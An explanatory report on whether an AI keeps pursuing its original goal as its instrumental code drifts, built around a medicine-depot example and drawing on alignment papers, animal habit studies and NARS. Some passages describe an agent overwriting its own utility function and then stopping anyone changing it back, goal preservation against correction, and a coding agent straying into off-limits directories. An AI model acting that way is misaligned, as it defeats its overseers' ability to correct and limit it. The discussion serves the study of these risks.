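# Whether an AI still pursues its original goal after its instrumental code has drifted

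## The question and the terms it needs

Goal stability, a topic in the theory of artificial intelligence (AI), concerns whether a system that learns, or that alters its own program, keeps pursuing its original goals. Most writing on it comes from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the ends their makers intend. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), an early and influential paper on the topic, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that systems able to improve themselves would tend to clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions, which assign each outcome a number.

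A system also has plans, routines and habits that serve its goal, and these change too, often much faster than the goal does. If the routines change while the written goal stays the same, an observer can no longer be sure which of the two shows what the system is pursuing.

### A medicine depot

Suppose an AI runs a medicine depot. It takes orders from clinics, buys from suppliers and decides each morning which boxes go on which van. One file holds a sentence from its designers: "get medicines to clinics on time". That file is its goal record, a separate and readable statement of what the system should achieve. Its instrumental code is the route plans, forecasts, purchasing rules and learned preferences that it has because they once served that goal.

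Part of this code keeps the depot well stocked, which was good management at first. In the first year, the supplier trucks came irregularly. Suppose that holding back one order as a reserve made that delivery late, while having no reserve brought a 40 per cent chance of a shortage that would make five deliveries late. The reserve then caused one late delivery and prevented two on average (0.4 × 5). So the system learned to hold boxes back, and because full shelves kept coinciding with good months, it learned to hold back more. Then the suppliers improved, and the chance of a shortage fell to 10 per cent. The reserve now prevents half a late delivery on average (0.1 × 5) and still causes one. Yet the stocking routine keeps growing, and clinics wait for medicines that the depot already has.

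What the depot AI pursues at this point seems to depend on what has happened to the record. There are four cases.

- (A) The record is unchanged, and the system consults it at every decision.
- (B) The record is unchanged, but the system no longer consults it. An update meant to save time sends each morning's orders straight to the stocking routine.
- (C) An update has rewritten the record to read "keep stock high", and the system consults the new version.
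- (D) A clean-up of old files has deleted the record, and the stocking routine decides alone.

On an ordinary morning, all four depots may look the same from outside, with the same boxes on the same shelves. In case A, the system scores every plan by punctual deliveries, using a forecast from its instrumental code. If that code still puts the chance of a shortage at 40 per cent, holding the boxes back gets the best score, even though releasing them would serve punctual delivery better. The vans would leave if the forecast were corrected, so the natural verdict is that this depot pursues punctual delivery and is wrong about how to achieve it.

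In a less comfortable version of A, the system has come to count an order as "on time" if it leaves as soon as the reserve allows. Herd, Read and colleagues, in *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, call this representation drift, in which a learning system revises its interpretation of the world and so applies a fixed goal differently. Their example is a person who decides that cows should count as pets and so should have the same protection. Here, a better forecast would not lead the system to release the boxes, even though the wording of the record has not changed and the system reads it every morning.

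A better forecast doesn't help in B either, because the routine holds boxes back whenever the shelves are below its reserve level. Editing the record wouldn't help. If someone replaced the sentence with an order to close the depot, the vans would run as before. The record in B is inert, meaning that changing it would not change what the system does, whereas in A it is live. An engineer who opens B's file finds a different goal from the one a clinic manager infers by watching the vans.

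Case C looks easiest, since the record and the behaviour agree again and both point to high stock. But unlike the routine in B, which can only repeat what it learned, a system that plans from the record "keep stock high" can look for new ways to do so, such as cancelling vans or turning away the clinics that order most. Carlsmith, in *“Clean” vs. “messy” goal-directedness*, uses the word "sphex-ish" for systems whose apparent pursuit of a goal comes from brittle rules of thumb, which stop promoting the goal once circumstances shift a little. He treats this as a matter of degree and suspects that humans fall somewhere in the middle. So the depot in B may produce high stock without pursuing it.

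The system in D makes the same decisions as the one in B, because deleting a file that no process reads doesn't change any of them. Anyone who thinks that B still pursues punctual delivery and D does not has to base that difference on the unread sentence in the file. The deletion does matter to anyone who might want to correct the system, because B still contains the original wording and D does not.

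### Goals, utility and change

An agent pursues a terminal goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps to reach another goal. For the depot AI, punctual delivery was terminal and full shelves were instrumental. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls terminal goals "final". In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) notes that an intelligent agent will routinely change its subgoals as it learns more. If the system had cut its reserve when the suppliers improved, nobody would have said that its terminal goal had changed.

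An instrumental goal can also become a terminal one. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside call this intrinsification in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). They give the example of money, which people first want for what it buys but may come to want even when they have nothing in mind to buy. The same would be true of the depot system if it kept the shelves full for their own sake.

People disagree about how much the word "terminal" should include. In an online discussion, *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a co-author of a paper on goal preservation counts any non-instrumental goal as terminal. A critic there means something stronger, the way Gandhi cared about avoiding murder, which would also have made him resist any change that left him caring less about it. The weaker definition is the better starting point because it leaves open whether the depot AI would guard its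 goal against change.

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, describes a utility function as a real-valued function that expresses how desirable different outcomes are. The simplest one for the depot counts punctual deliveries, so a month with 96 of them scores 96, and a month with 80 scores 80 even if the warehouse is full. This function already settles questions that the sentence in the record leaves open, such as whether one delivery ten days late is worse than ten deliveries one day late, and whether insulin counts for more than bandages. Omohundro makes a similar point about a chess-playing machine that is also supposed to play checkers and needs some way to weigh one against the other. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability and adds the results to get the expected utility, as in the arithmetic about the reserve.

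Self-modification is when a system changes its own code or goal record, on purpose or as a side effect. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) point out in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that any agent can in principle do this if it is part of the environment it acts on and has versatile enough means of acting. If the depot AI wrote the update in case B itself, it modified itself for speed and disconnected its goal record as a side effect. Omohundro called self-modification a sensitive action because of this sort of accident. A change that subtly alters the system's goals could make it behave badly, judged by its present goals, for its whole future.

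This report uses "drift" narrowly, for a gradual change in instrumental code that nobody chose as a change of goal and that leaves the code serving the original goal less well or serving something else. The growth of the reserve is drift, but the rewriting of the record in C is not, although drift may have led up to it. *Technical Report* (2025), a study of language-model agents, gives the more everyday example of a coding agent that is allowed to edit only certain files and keeps to them at first, then gradually strays into directories that are off limits. Hendrycks and his co-authors use "goal drift" for changes in the goals themselves. Applying "drift" only to the code leaves open whether the goal has also changed, which is the question in dispute.

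The original goal is the one the system was first given or first had, and the current goal is the one it has now. In all four cases the original goal is punctual delivery. In C the current goal is fairly clearly high stock. In B the current goal depends on whether one judges by the record or by the code.

Some systems never had a record of their goal. Omohundro allows that designers may at first encode a goal implicitly, "buried" in an algorithm. A depot AI trained on years of good dispatching, with no written goal to consult, would have only a built-in goal, which shows in what its code tends to bring about. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* observes that many humans, too, are goal-directed without a goal "baked into the brain" for them to choose actions by.

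When a goal is built in, an observer has to infer even the original goal, and can confuse it with a more or less specific one. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises the problem of distinguishing a goal from a more finely specified version of it, for example winning a tennis match from winning it within a certain margin. Similarly, an AI with the goal "deliver on time" and one with the goal "deliver on time without emptying a shelf" might send out the same vans for years, until a shortage came.

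### Now, later, and by its own lights

Describing what a system pursues now, predicting what it will pursue later, and judging what it rationally ought to pursue by its own standards are different tasks. It is easy to confuse them without noticing.

If the system in case C still consults its old record on the evening before the update, it pursues punctual delivery that night and will pursue high stock from the next day. We can be certain of both facts and still not know whether letting the update run is a mistake by the system's own goal. Someone who thinks it is a mistake can still predict that the update will run, since systems make mistakes.

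Bostrom deliberately separates predicting what an AI will do from judging whether it is rational. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning because he wants to know what different systems would do, and a system that fails substantial normative tests could still be very powerful. The usual argument for goal preservation is that an agent is more likely to reach its present goal if it still has that goal later. This argument starts with a reason for acting and ends with a forecast of what the agent will do. The co-author in the timing-problem discussion makes no such forecast and claims only that an AI that abandoned its goal would not be instrumentally irrational for doing so.

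Judging a system "by its own lights" also requires choosing which goal to judge by. The update is a disaster by tonight's goal, even though the full warehouse is a success by tomorrow's. In case B, we have to choose between the record and the code even at a single moment, so we must decide what that system pursues now before we can say what it ought to do by its own lights. Whether any of this is good for the clinics is a separate question.

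### Two opposed answers

One answer is that an agent's current goals determine what it will pursue. Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it, whether it uses neural networks or theorem provers. On this view, code is a means to the goal. The stocking routine is worth keeping only as long as it helps deliveries, and a capable system that notices the harm will cut it back. If the goal is implicit in an algorithm, Omohundro expects the system to work out what it is and state it clearly, so that later modifications will serve it. Carlsmith describes a matching picture of the mind, in which a "goal slot" is separate from a "goal-pursuing engine", and changing what is in the slot directs the same engine towards a new end. Depot A then pursues punctual delivery, however clumsily, and depot C pursues high stock.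 For depot B, a defender of this answer still has to say whether a record that the system never reads counts as its current goal.

The other answer is that the code that carries out the goals also determines what the system pursues. Herd and his colleagues hold that any kind of learning may change a system's effective motivations, and that a system that learns from reward pursues a mix of goals implicit in the relative strengths of its rewards. They argue that people come to value subgoals for their own sake, as when a Christian loses the faith but still thinks helping the poor is worthwhile. Carlsmith contrasts the clean picture with a "messy" one, in which cognition is a tangle of local heuristics and impulses, and terminal goals, instrumental goals and beliefs are hard to tell apart. He leaves open how well either picture will fit real AI systems. Even Bostrom remarks that for an agent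 to "have" a set of motivations, they may need to be functionally integrated with its decision processes, and the record in depot B is not. Some also doubt that a system would try to uncover its buried goals. The forum post *Why would an AI try to figure out its goals?* objects that a program that merely happens to make intelligent decisions has no particular reason to stabilise its goals. On this answer, depots B and D pursue whatever the stocking routine tends to bring about, and depot A may pursue a mixture. Nobody could then predict what a system will do from its current goal alone, because the code that acts on the goal helps determine what the goal is.

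## Goals kept in a record and goals built into code

The four depots differ in whether the system reads its goal when it decides. Computer scientists and psychologists have studied this difference, mostly under other names, and a small calculation shows how it works.

### A planner and a table of values

Suppose the depot AI has one spare box each morning and can hold it or return it to the supplier for a refund. Over the past year, half of the boxes it held were later delivered. In its goal record, a delivery is worth 10 points and a refund is worth 1 point.

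A planner goes through the same steps every morning. It reads the record and predicts what each action would lead to. Here, holding the box gives an even chance of a delivery, and returning it gives a certain refund. The planner scores these outcomes by the record, so holding gets 0.5 × 10 = 5 points and returning gets 1. Then it takes the action with the higher score. If a decision has several stages, the planner chains its short-term predictions and scores the outcome at the end of each chain. Daw, Niv and Dayan call this tree search in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, because the possible futures branch at every step.

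Another system could make the same choice without predicting anything. It keeps a table with 5 beside "hold" and 1 beside "return", and each morning it takes the action with the larger number. Daw and colleagues call such numbers cached values. Each one summarises how much reward has tended to follow an action, and the system adjusts it after every result:

new value = old value + learning rate × (result − old value)

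Half of the held boxes earned 10 points and half earned nothing, so the number beside "hold" has settled around 5. The table doesn't record that the points came from deliveries.

Suppose deliveries become worthless, and someone changes the 10 in the record to 0. The next morning, the planner computes 0.5 × 0 = 0 and returns the box. The other system still has 5 beside "hold", so it keeps holding boxes and earning nothing until that value drops below the refund. With a learning rate of 0.1, this takes sixteen wasted boxes. The value is 4.5 after the first, 4.05 after the second, 1.03 after the fifteenth and 0.93 after the sixteenth.

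The delay is worse for actions further from the reward. Say the system also has a cached value for ordering a box, which it adjusts towards the value of "hold" instead of waiting to see whether a delivery follows. On the first day after the change, "hold" is still at 5 when the system makes this adjustment, so the value of ordering stays at 5. It falls to 4.95 on the second day and 4.86 on the third, by which time the value of "hold" has fallen to 3.65.

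Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from reward which actions to take, can produce either system. Researchers call the planner model-based, because it relies on a model of what actions lead to, and the table model-free. The table needs less computation. A planner with three options each morning that looks ten mornings ahead faces 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences, whereas the table holds three numbers. Daw and his co-authors point out that tree search can also go wrong because it depends on many predictions. A fixed routine, such as "hold a box whenever the shelves are below the reserve level", needs even less computation than the table and has no values to compare.

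### Live and inert records

A goal record is live, rather than inert, if editing it would change what the AI does. Finding the file doesn't show that it would, and neither does watching the depot run normally.

A small edit to a recorded goal may not change the planner's behaviour. If someone lowers its value for a delivery from 10 to 8, holding a box still scores 4 against 1 for the refund, so the planner acts as before. Its behaviour changes only when a delivery is worth less than 2. One edit that changes nothing therefore does not show that the record has no effect on behaviour.

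The answer also depends on how long one waits. If the table system still gets its points from the record, the edit to zero makes no difference on the first morning but changes what the system does within a few weeks, after sixteen wasted boxes. If the designers have switched learning off, the record no longer affects the system's decisions at all, even though it once shaped every number in the table.

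A system that has both a planner and a table can shorten the wait. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* discusses systems in which the model-based part supplies examples for the model-free part to learn from. The depot's planner could simulate sixteen mornings overnight, and by dawn the table would favour the refund without the depot wasting a real box.

A record can also be inside the model rather than in a file. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) looked for explicit representations of goals in large language models as they wrote code. It found components, which it calls goal heads, that let an observer state the model's next operation in words several tokens (pieces of text) before the model starts to carry it out. Such a reading shows that the model contains information about what it will do next. To find out whether the model uses that information, researchers would have to alter it and see whether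 the model then writes different code.

### Testing animals for habits

Psychologists can change how much a rat wants its reward, much as someone might edit a goal stored in a file. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them another for free. They then taught one group to dislike the earned food and the other group to dislike the free food. When the rats got the lever back, those that disliked the earned food pressed it less than the others.

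The lever produced no food during this test. If it had, a rat that disliked the food could have lowered a cached value through experience, as the table system does. Because there was no food to learn from, the difference between the groups must have come from what the rats already knew about the lever and the food it used to produce. Psychologists call behaviour that passes this test goal-directed, and behaviour that continues regardless of the reward's value habitual.

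Training can turn one kind of goal into the other. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) had 27 mice press a lever for a nutritional drink, flavoured with chocolate for some and vanilla for others. After the same initial training, one group practised for two more days and the other for seven. During this practice, presses were rewarded only after unpredictable gaps averaging 30 seconds.

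Before each test, a mouse could drink as much as it liked of one flavour for 45 minutes. On one test day this was the flavour it had worked for, so it was already full of the reward. On the other day it was the other flavour, which controlled for being full. The mouse then had ten minutes with the lever, again without any reward. The order of the two tests varied between mice.

Mice with two days of practice pressed far less when they were already full of the flavour they worked for (p < 0.0001). Those with seven days showed no significant difference between the two test days (p = 0.63). This doesn't prove that the difference was zero, but the contrast between the groups was strong (F(1,25) = 29.57). The researchers also tried a schedule on which the drink arrived by itself every 20 seconds and any press restarted the wait. The heavily trained mice kept pressing, and so got fewer drinks than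 the others.

Manusky and colleagues also used a drug to silence the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region that earlier research had linked to habits. Heavily trained mice then pressed the lever less for a flavour they had had enough of, just as the briefly trained mice did. So the connection between the lever and the flavour had apparently survived the extra practice, even though it no longer controlled the pressing, much as the unread instruction survives in case B.

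Daw and his co-authors explain the shift by proposing that the brain follows whichever controller is less uncertain about an action's value. A planner learns more from each experience, so it has the advantage early on. Cached values need more experience, but looking them up adds no error, while each step of a planner's search does. With long training, cached values can therefore become more reliable.

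The theory also fits some exceptions. Rats that learn two actions for two different foods stay sensitive to the foods' value even after long training. There is weaker evidence that entering the food tray, the last action before the reward, stays sensitive when pressing the lever no longer does. So a rat may press the lever out of habit and then go to the tray only if it wants the food. If AI systems can also combine habits with goal-directed actions, a record of the goal could affect one step of a task and have no effect on another.

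The evidence for the shift in humans is much weaker. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2009 study in which people with three days of training kept pressing keys for a food they had already eaten until full, while people with one day of training cut back. Three later studies failed to replicate the finding. In two of them, most participants kept pressing however long they had trained, and the researchers concluded that the task creates habits within a day.

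Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspected instead that many of those participants still wanted the food, since they didn't have to eat it on the spot and might have liked some for later. So the researchers ran a version with money, in which devaluation turned a gain into a loss. Among 107 participants, three days of training produced no more habitual pressing than one day, and most people adjusted their pressing to the new value. Pressing that looked habitual was more common among people for whom the devaluation had worked less well, including some who had misunderstood the instructions. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) reports trouble with the other standard test, in which responding prevents the reward.

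An engineer could make the same mistake with a goal record. If she edits a backup copy and the depot carries on as before, she still doesn't know whether the working copy affects what the depot does.

### A stored function or this function

Even if the record is live, the system could be using it in more than one way. Its goal might be "maximise whatever function is stored here", which refers to a location. Or its goal might be "maximise this function", which refers to the function itself, wherever it is stored. Agents with these two goals make the same decisions as long as the record stays the same.

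The pointer agent and the content agent behave differently once they can overwrite the stored function. Suppose the function counts punctual deliveries, and the best plan yields 96 next month. Either agent could instead replace the function with one that always returns 100, and then make no deliveries. The pointer agent scores that future with the function that would then be in the file, gets 100, and makes the replacement. The content agent counts punctual deliveries, gets 0, and leaves the file alone.

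Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface and earns reward for winning. A bug lets it type a command that sets its utility to 1 in all circumstances. If it does, its utility is perfect from then on, and it only has to stop anyone from changing it back.

In their formal model of such agents, each action has two parts, a move in the world and a choice of the utility function for the next step. At time *t*, the agent uses its current utility function, *u*ₜ, to calculate which action has the highest value. The content agent and the pointer agent differ in how this calculation treats later steps. The content agent scores them all by *u*ₜ, while the pointer agent scores each one by the function it will have by then.

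If someone else overwrites the file with "keep stock high", the pointer agent will fill the shelves. In one sense its goal hasn't changed, because its goal was always to maximise whichever function the file stored. On this reading, the system in case C still pursues its original goal, although the designers who asked for punctual deliveries would probably disagree.

The edit's effect on the content agent depends on where its decision code gets the goal. If the delivery count is part of that code and the file is only a copy, the edit has no effect and the vans leave as usual. If the code loads the function from the file each morning, the content agent fills the shelves too, and nothing it does that day distinguishes it from the pointer agent. The two agents differed the evening before, when the content agent would have scored the edit as a loss.

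### Utility functions that exist only in a description

None of this applies to a system that stores no utility function, though people call such systems utility maximisers too. In decision theory, the term can simply mean that an agent chooses as if it were maximising some utility function. That function need not correspond to any variable in the agent's program.

A construction by Everitt and his co-authors shows how little this can require. For any policy, meaning any rule that selects an action given what has happened so far, they define a utility function that equals 1 whenever the latest action is the one the policy would choose and 0 otherwise. The policy is optimal for that function. The stocking routine in depot D, for example, maximises the number of mornings on which the depot follows the stocking routine. No line of the routine's code contains this function, so an engineer has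 nothing to overwrite, and it makes no sense to ask whether the function is live.

The numbers in the table system aren't its utility function either. The 5 beside "hold" is an estimate of how many points holding a box brings, and it can be badly out of date, as it was when deliveries lost their value.

Since the construction works for every policy, including a random-looking one, it can't show what goal a system has. "This depot keeps its stock high" is a more useful description because it could turn out to be false. It implies, for instance, that the depot would look for a new supplier if the old one closed. People disagree about how much evidence of this kind is enough to say that a system has a goal.

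### Reading a record takes code

A live record raises a different problem, because its words or symbols have to connect with the system's picture of the world. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) recommends separating the form of a goal representation from its meaning, much as linguists separate syntax from semantics. When the depot redefined "on time", the form of its goal stayed the same but the meaning changed.

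Herd and colleagues illustrate the same problem with an agent whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Its designers describe diamond as carbon atoms, each attached to four others. If the agent starts with a physics in which atoms are basic and later adopts one based on quarks and fields, its new model of the world may have no item labelled "carbon atom". Some piece of code then has to determine which arrangements of quarks and fields count as one.

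Reasonable rules for identifying diamond can disagree. Most carbon atoms have six neutrons, and about one in a hundred has seven. If the code identifies carbon by its six protons, diamonds made of the heavier atoms count in full. If it uses the mass of a typical carbon atom, they don't, and the agent might break them up for material. Under a very strict rule, nothing might count as diamond, and every plan would then score zero. In all these cases the record is the same and still affects the agent's behavior, since replacing "diamond" with "graphite" would change what the agent makes.

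Herd and his co-authors expect representation drift to be far worse for goals that nobody can describe physically. An AI that is supposed to make people happy might start with conventional methods and later conclude that forcing heroin on them serves the goal better. Telling it to check before doing anything people might dislike would help somewhat, but it would have to interpret that instruction too.

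They also see a trade-off in how to keep a system's learned values from drifting. The obvious way is to fix its goal and make it predict outcomes afresh for every decision, as a planner does, but then everything depends on how the system interprets that goal. A more human-like system, in which many concepts carry some value of their own, might be steadier when one concept shifts, because the others limit the effect. But in such a system, means can acquire value in their own right, through intrinsification.

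A planner also doesn't score every possible plan. Herd and his colleagues cite the proposal that people use cached values to drop some branches of the tree of possible plans before working out where they lead, and they think an AI would need a similar shortcut. A depot planner might drop "send out the whole reserve" because that has gone badly in the past. It would then never compare this plan with the record, even if it scored the rest faithfully. They suggest letting cached values guide the system's thoughts but requiring a full prediction of the outcome before it acts, especially before it changes its own motivation. A plan that cached values had already ruled out would still get no such prediction.

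### Between planning and autopilot

Few real agents are purely one kind or the other. In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed a multistep task in which planning and cached values lead to different patterns of choice. Both influenced people's choices, and both were reflected in a brain signal that the researchers had expected to reflect cached values alone.

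Evidence from language-model agents can be similarly mixed. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested one in a small world where a locked door blocked the way to its goal. The agent collected the key and got through every time. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the agent still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. The agent collects the key just by entering the same cell, so in some of these runs the key may simply have been on its route, but the study concludes that useless objects that resemble goals systematically influence the agent.

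Carlsmith thinks much of human life falls in a hazy area between autopilot and explicit pursuit of a goal. Someone walks past a jar of cookies and reaches in without deciding to. A person who lives by "honesty is the best policy" doesn't work out each time whether honesty serves some further end. Yet people can also reason their way through a task they have never done before, often quite well on the first attempt, which rigid habits alone would not allow.

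Carlsmith doesn't regard the habits as a defect that more intelligence would remove. A bond trader with good instincts will often beat one who reasons through every trade, although the same instincts might fail in cryptocurrency. AI systems also have a reason to rely on such shortcuts, because their time and computing power are limited. He adds that acting without deliberation can still be flexible.

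In people, skills and values can also be hard to separate. Carlsmith imagines two equally capable workers on a factory farm. Bob cares about animals and works there to earn money for animal charities, while Fred simply loves doing the work efficiently. Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob's compassion gets in the way even when he is trying his best. If an AI were like Bob, replacing the goal in a "goal slot" would not be enough to redirect it. Training might also have to change its heuristics, its tastes and what it pays attention to.

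The test for a live record has equally mixed results with people. If someone asked the bond trader to lose money on purpose for a day, she would probably do so on the trades she stopped to think about, but make a profit on some of the others before she noticed.

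## How code written as a means drifts from its end

The bond trader's instincts began as a means of making money, and some of them still work that way on a day when she wants to lose it. In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, the psychologist Gordon Allport (1937) argued that motives similarly persist after their original purposes are gone. His opponents, including Freud, explained every adult interest by a few instincts or needs that all people share. Allport agreed that adult motives grow out of earlier ones, but he called the remaining tie "historical, not functional".

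One of his examples is a sailor who went to sea to earn a living and is now a wealthy banker, yet longs for the sea more than ever. A good workman can't bring himself to do a slipshod job, even when his standards cost him money. A young mother looks after an unwanted baby because she fears the law and the neighbours, and comes to love him through caring for him. Years later he may be a criminal who drains her savings, and she still stands by him. In each case the activity continues while the reason for it changes, without anyone deciding to adopt a new goal.

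Allport also cited experiments on animals. Rats that learn a habit while hungry often perform it when full. Rats that have practised a long, difficult path keep using it for a time after learning a short, easy one. In another experiment, a researcher put collodion, a sticky solution, on rats' ears, which made the rats clean and scratch them. A month after the experiment began, a microscope showed no trace of irritation, but the rats were still making a great many cleaning movements.

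A habit can outlast its purpose without becoming a new goal. The rat on the long path repeats what it learned, but eventually stops. The mother has to do things for her grown son that she never did for him as a baby, so she must be aiming at something beyond the old routine. The stocking routine in depot B resembles the rat's habit.

The psychologist William McDougall objected that if learned activities could become motives, the most practised ones should drive people hardest, yet people rarely walk or get dressed for the sake of it. Allport replied that an activity is its own motive only while the person is still perfecting it. A child learning to walk does it for its own sake, but once walking is automatic, it only serves other motives. People stay motivated by art and science because nobody ever finishes them. By this standard, a routine that restocks shelves to a fixed level is a poor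 candidate for a new motive, and a system that always tries to make them fuller is a better one. Allport was describing human discontent, though, which software may not have.

### Derived goals in NARS

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, applies Allport's idea to machines. People give his program NARS (Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System) its original goals, and it derives further goals from them. As Wang explains in *A General Theory of Intelligence*, each derivation also needs a belief. If NARS ran the depot, it might have the goal of getting insulin to a clinic and believe that full shelves lead to clinics getting insulin. It would then derive the goal of keeping the shelves full. The belief only summarises experience, so it can be wrong or go out of date.

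NARS doesn't act on a new goal at once. Hahm, Xu and Wang (2021), in *Goal Generation and Management in NARS*, describe how it first combines the evidence for and against the goal into two numbers. The frequency, *f*, measures how desirable the evidence makes the goal look, and the confidence, *c*, measures how much evidence there is. Together they give an expected desirability, *d*:

d = c × (f − 0.5) + 0.5

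The system pursues the goal when *d* is above a threshold, say 0.7. If the insulin order gives "keep the shelves full" a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.3, *d* is 0.65 and the system doesn't pursue it. Orders for bandages and antibiotics then lead to the same derived goal, which raises its confidence to 0.5 and *d* to 0.75, so the system starts filling shelves. When the clinic has its insulin, the insulin order disappears, but the goal of full shelves stays in memory and competes with other goals for the system's attention.

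An ordinary program stops a subroutine when the routine that called it no longer needs it. Wang has two reasons for not treating derived goals this way, and both follow from his definition of intelligence as adapting with insufficient knowledge and resources. A system with limited time and memory can't keep a complete history of where its goals came from, let alone check it at every decision. It also can't be sure that a goal is useless just because the goal it was derived from is gone. Full shelves, for example, may still serve other goals or be needed again for tomorrow's orders.

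The original goals compete with the derived ones without any protection, and the system keeps dropping low-priority goals. Hahm and his co-authors accept that a very long-lived NARS may no longer desire the goals it started with. The system makes every inference that leads to this change, but it never decides to replace an original goal. Wang calls the result "goal alienation". A derived goal can come to have little to do with its parent and even prevent the system from achieving it, as the reserve does when it keeps medicines from the clinics.

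Wang thinks this drift comes with intelligence and is often beneficial. People now enjoy music and games for their own sake, whatever purpose these once served. He argues that a system that derived only goals it could prove consistent with its original ones would be no more intelligent than a conventional computer. That conclusion depends heavily on his definition of intelligence. His argument rules out a proof for every derived goal, but a system could still check its most resource-intensive or least reversible plans against the original goal.

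NARS derives goals from its beliefs as well as its original goals, so designers who choose only the original goals control only part of the result. Wang therefore advises them to control what the system experiences too, which he compares to bringing up a child. In *Motivation Management in AGI Systems* (2012), he expects dangerous derived goals, such as acquiring resources, to form and recommends preventing them from becoming dominant, as people do with many of their own desires. But experience also changes the priorities in NARS, so whatever keeps a dangerous goal from becoming dominant could weaken.

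A commenter on the forum post *Pei Wang: Motivation Management in AGI Systems* asked whether Wang meant that any practical way of deriving goals must produce inconsistencies, or that inconsistencies are desirable. Wang seems to hold that they are unavoidable and sometimes welcome. Only the claim that they are unavoidable matters for prediction, and it doesn't settle how large they will be. The departure from the original goal could be as small as a depot holding back one box too many or as large as a depot never sending a van.

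### Muehlhauser's objections

Muehlhauser and Wang (2012) disagreed in *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* about whether designers could make an AI safe by giving it the right goals. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that studied the safety of advanced AI, thought that a wide range of capable systems would develop similar instrumental goals, whatever their final goals were. Wang answered that an adaptive system's goals depend on its experience, so nobody can restrict its goals without restricting its experience.

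Wang also thought that Muehlhauser had the wrong kind of machine in mind. Muehlhauser replied that he meant any system that could use resources efficiently to achieve its goals, including one with limited knowledge and computing power. Wang thought this definition was so broad that it covered designs too different to support any interesting conclusion.

In his most relevant objection, on 19 April, Muehlhauser agreed that experience would change an AI's instrumental goals but expected an advanced AI to protect its final ones, based on the usual argument for goal preservation. He also argued that people can predict what a capable system will aim at without predicting each step. If a superintelligent machine's only final goal were to play through *Super Mario Bros* within 30 minutes, he would be fairly confident that it would do so.

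Wang had already argued that even fixed goals don't determine what a system brings about, because the outcome also depends on its knowledge and resources. Muehlhauser accepted this, but thought the outcome would become easier to predict as the system gained more of both. Wang never answered the point about final goals. The next day he wrote that they had made their different beliefs clear, and ended the exchange.

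The design of NARS suggests a possible reply to Muehlhauser's argument, which requires a system that treats some of its goals as final and the rest as means. NARS treats a derived goal the same way as the goal it came from, and keeps only an incomplete record of which goals came from which. If it tried to protect its present goals, it might therefore protect a derived goal, such as keeping shelves full, along with the original goal of making deliveries.

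In his paper later that year, Wang addressed the related idea that an AI could keep its goals stable through many self-modifications. He objected that a system with limited resources can't accurately know the consequences of its actions. His objection is a good reason to doubt that every attempt to preserve a goal will succeed, but it doesn't show that a system with a clearly marked final goal would have no reason to try.

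### When a sign of reward becomes a reward

NARS derives new goals by inference, but association can produce them too. Herd and colleagues use "motivation drift" for an actual change in preferences, as when someone learns to like mushrooms. They argue that in people, whatever predicts a reward becomes rewarding itself, including abstract ideas as well as tastes and smells. This lets people pursue money without working out each time what they will buy. It also leads them to redecorate and collect stamps while their neighbours go hungry. The researchers don't want artificial agents to change their goals that unpredictably.

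This drift goes further than the out-of-date value in the table system, which sixteen wasted boxes were enough to correct. Suppose full shelves have accompanied so many deliveries that the system gives itself 4 points every morning the shelves are full. If holding a box keeps them full, it still earns 4 points after deliveries become worthless. The value of "hold" settles at 4, and the refund, worth 1, never overtakes it. More experience won't correct this value, because it accurately predicts the points the system will receive. The system has changed what it counts as a good result without anyone choosing the change, even if its goal record still lists on-time delivery.

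An ordinary table learner wouldn't do this, because all its rewards come from outside. The danger arises in designs that let learned associations generate their own rewards, as Herd and his colleagues say the human brain does.

Hard-wiring the goal removes this danger, because full shelves would then bring no reward in themselves, but it makes representation drift more dangerous. Herd and his co-authors suspect that people are protected from such drift because value spreads by association, as with the lapsed Christian who still wants to help the poor. If a hard-wired depot began to count an order as delivered once the box had a label, it would have no separate concern for patients to restrain it.

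To prevent both motivation drift and representation drift, designers would have to specify the goal completely by hand, without using the system's own intelligence to interpret it. Herd and his colleagues think this is impossible for a goal such as human happiness, or too slow to be practical. That leaves designers to choose between the two kinds of drift. A human-like system might also deliberately tamper with its own rewards.

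A human-like system could also come to value imitations of what it originally valued. Herd and his co-authors imagine an agent that values fluffy bunnies and decides to simulate them because that is easier than keeping real ones. In the depot, the word "delivered" has appeared on a screen after every successful trip. If that word became rewarding in itself, the system could get the reward more easily by changing the display than by sending a van.

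They base all this on reasoning about designs, not on an experiment, and they call the protective effect a hypothesis. Their own examples both support and weaken it, since they also mention people who switch political preferences or start using drugs they once hated. So it isn't clear how much stability a human-like design would add.

Hendrycks and his co-authors describe much the same process, which they call intrinsification, but they start with an instrumental goal. If some condition often accompanies an AI's successes while it learns from reward, the AI may come to seek that condition even when it serves no purpose. They cite experiments in which receiving money activated the human brain's reward system as pleasant tastes do. These experiments show that money can act as a reward, but not that people would still want it if it could buy nothing.

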